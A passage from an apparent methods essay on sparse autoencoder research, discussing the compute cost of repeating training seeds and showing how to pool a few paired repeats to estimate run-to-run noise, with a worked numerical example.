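### Can anyone afford to repeat the largest runs?

Most researchers don't have the compute to repeat every run three times when a dictionary has millions of latents. Chanin gave this reason for using only one seed for the four very different SAEs. The objection is weaker than it looks in that case, because training two more seeds for each design would have taken 96 H100-hours, a fraction of what scoring the checkpoints took. Most of the additional compute would have gone to scoring 28 checkpoints of every new run, but comparing the designs requires scoring only the last few.

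For much larger dictionaries, a researcher can repeat a few settings once each and pool the results. If the two runs of each repeated setting differ by d, and there are m such pairs, then

s = √(Σd² / 2m)

Suppose five settings in a sweep of 30 are each run a second time with a new seed, and the two results differ by 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.01. Then s, the standard deviation between runs of the same setting, is 0.013, and the smallest reliable difference between two single runs is about 0.046. The five repeats add a sixth to the training compute, while three seeds for every setting would triple it. The method assumes that noise is similar across the sweep, so the repeats should be spread over its whole range.

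Training a few extra seeds, as McDougall and colleagues did, at least measures the noise in the models of interest. Estimating the noise on small dictionaries and assuming the same value for large ones would be riskier, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect of width on stability differs between models.

Researchers who can't repeat a training run even once have to make a narrower claim. They can test whether a particular dictionary has a latent that detects French using only fresh evaluation data, but claiming that an architecture learns better latents requires a second training run, however large the dictionary is.
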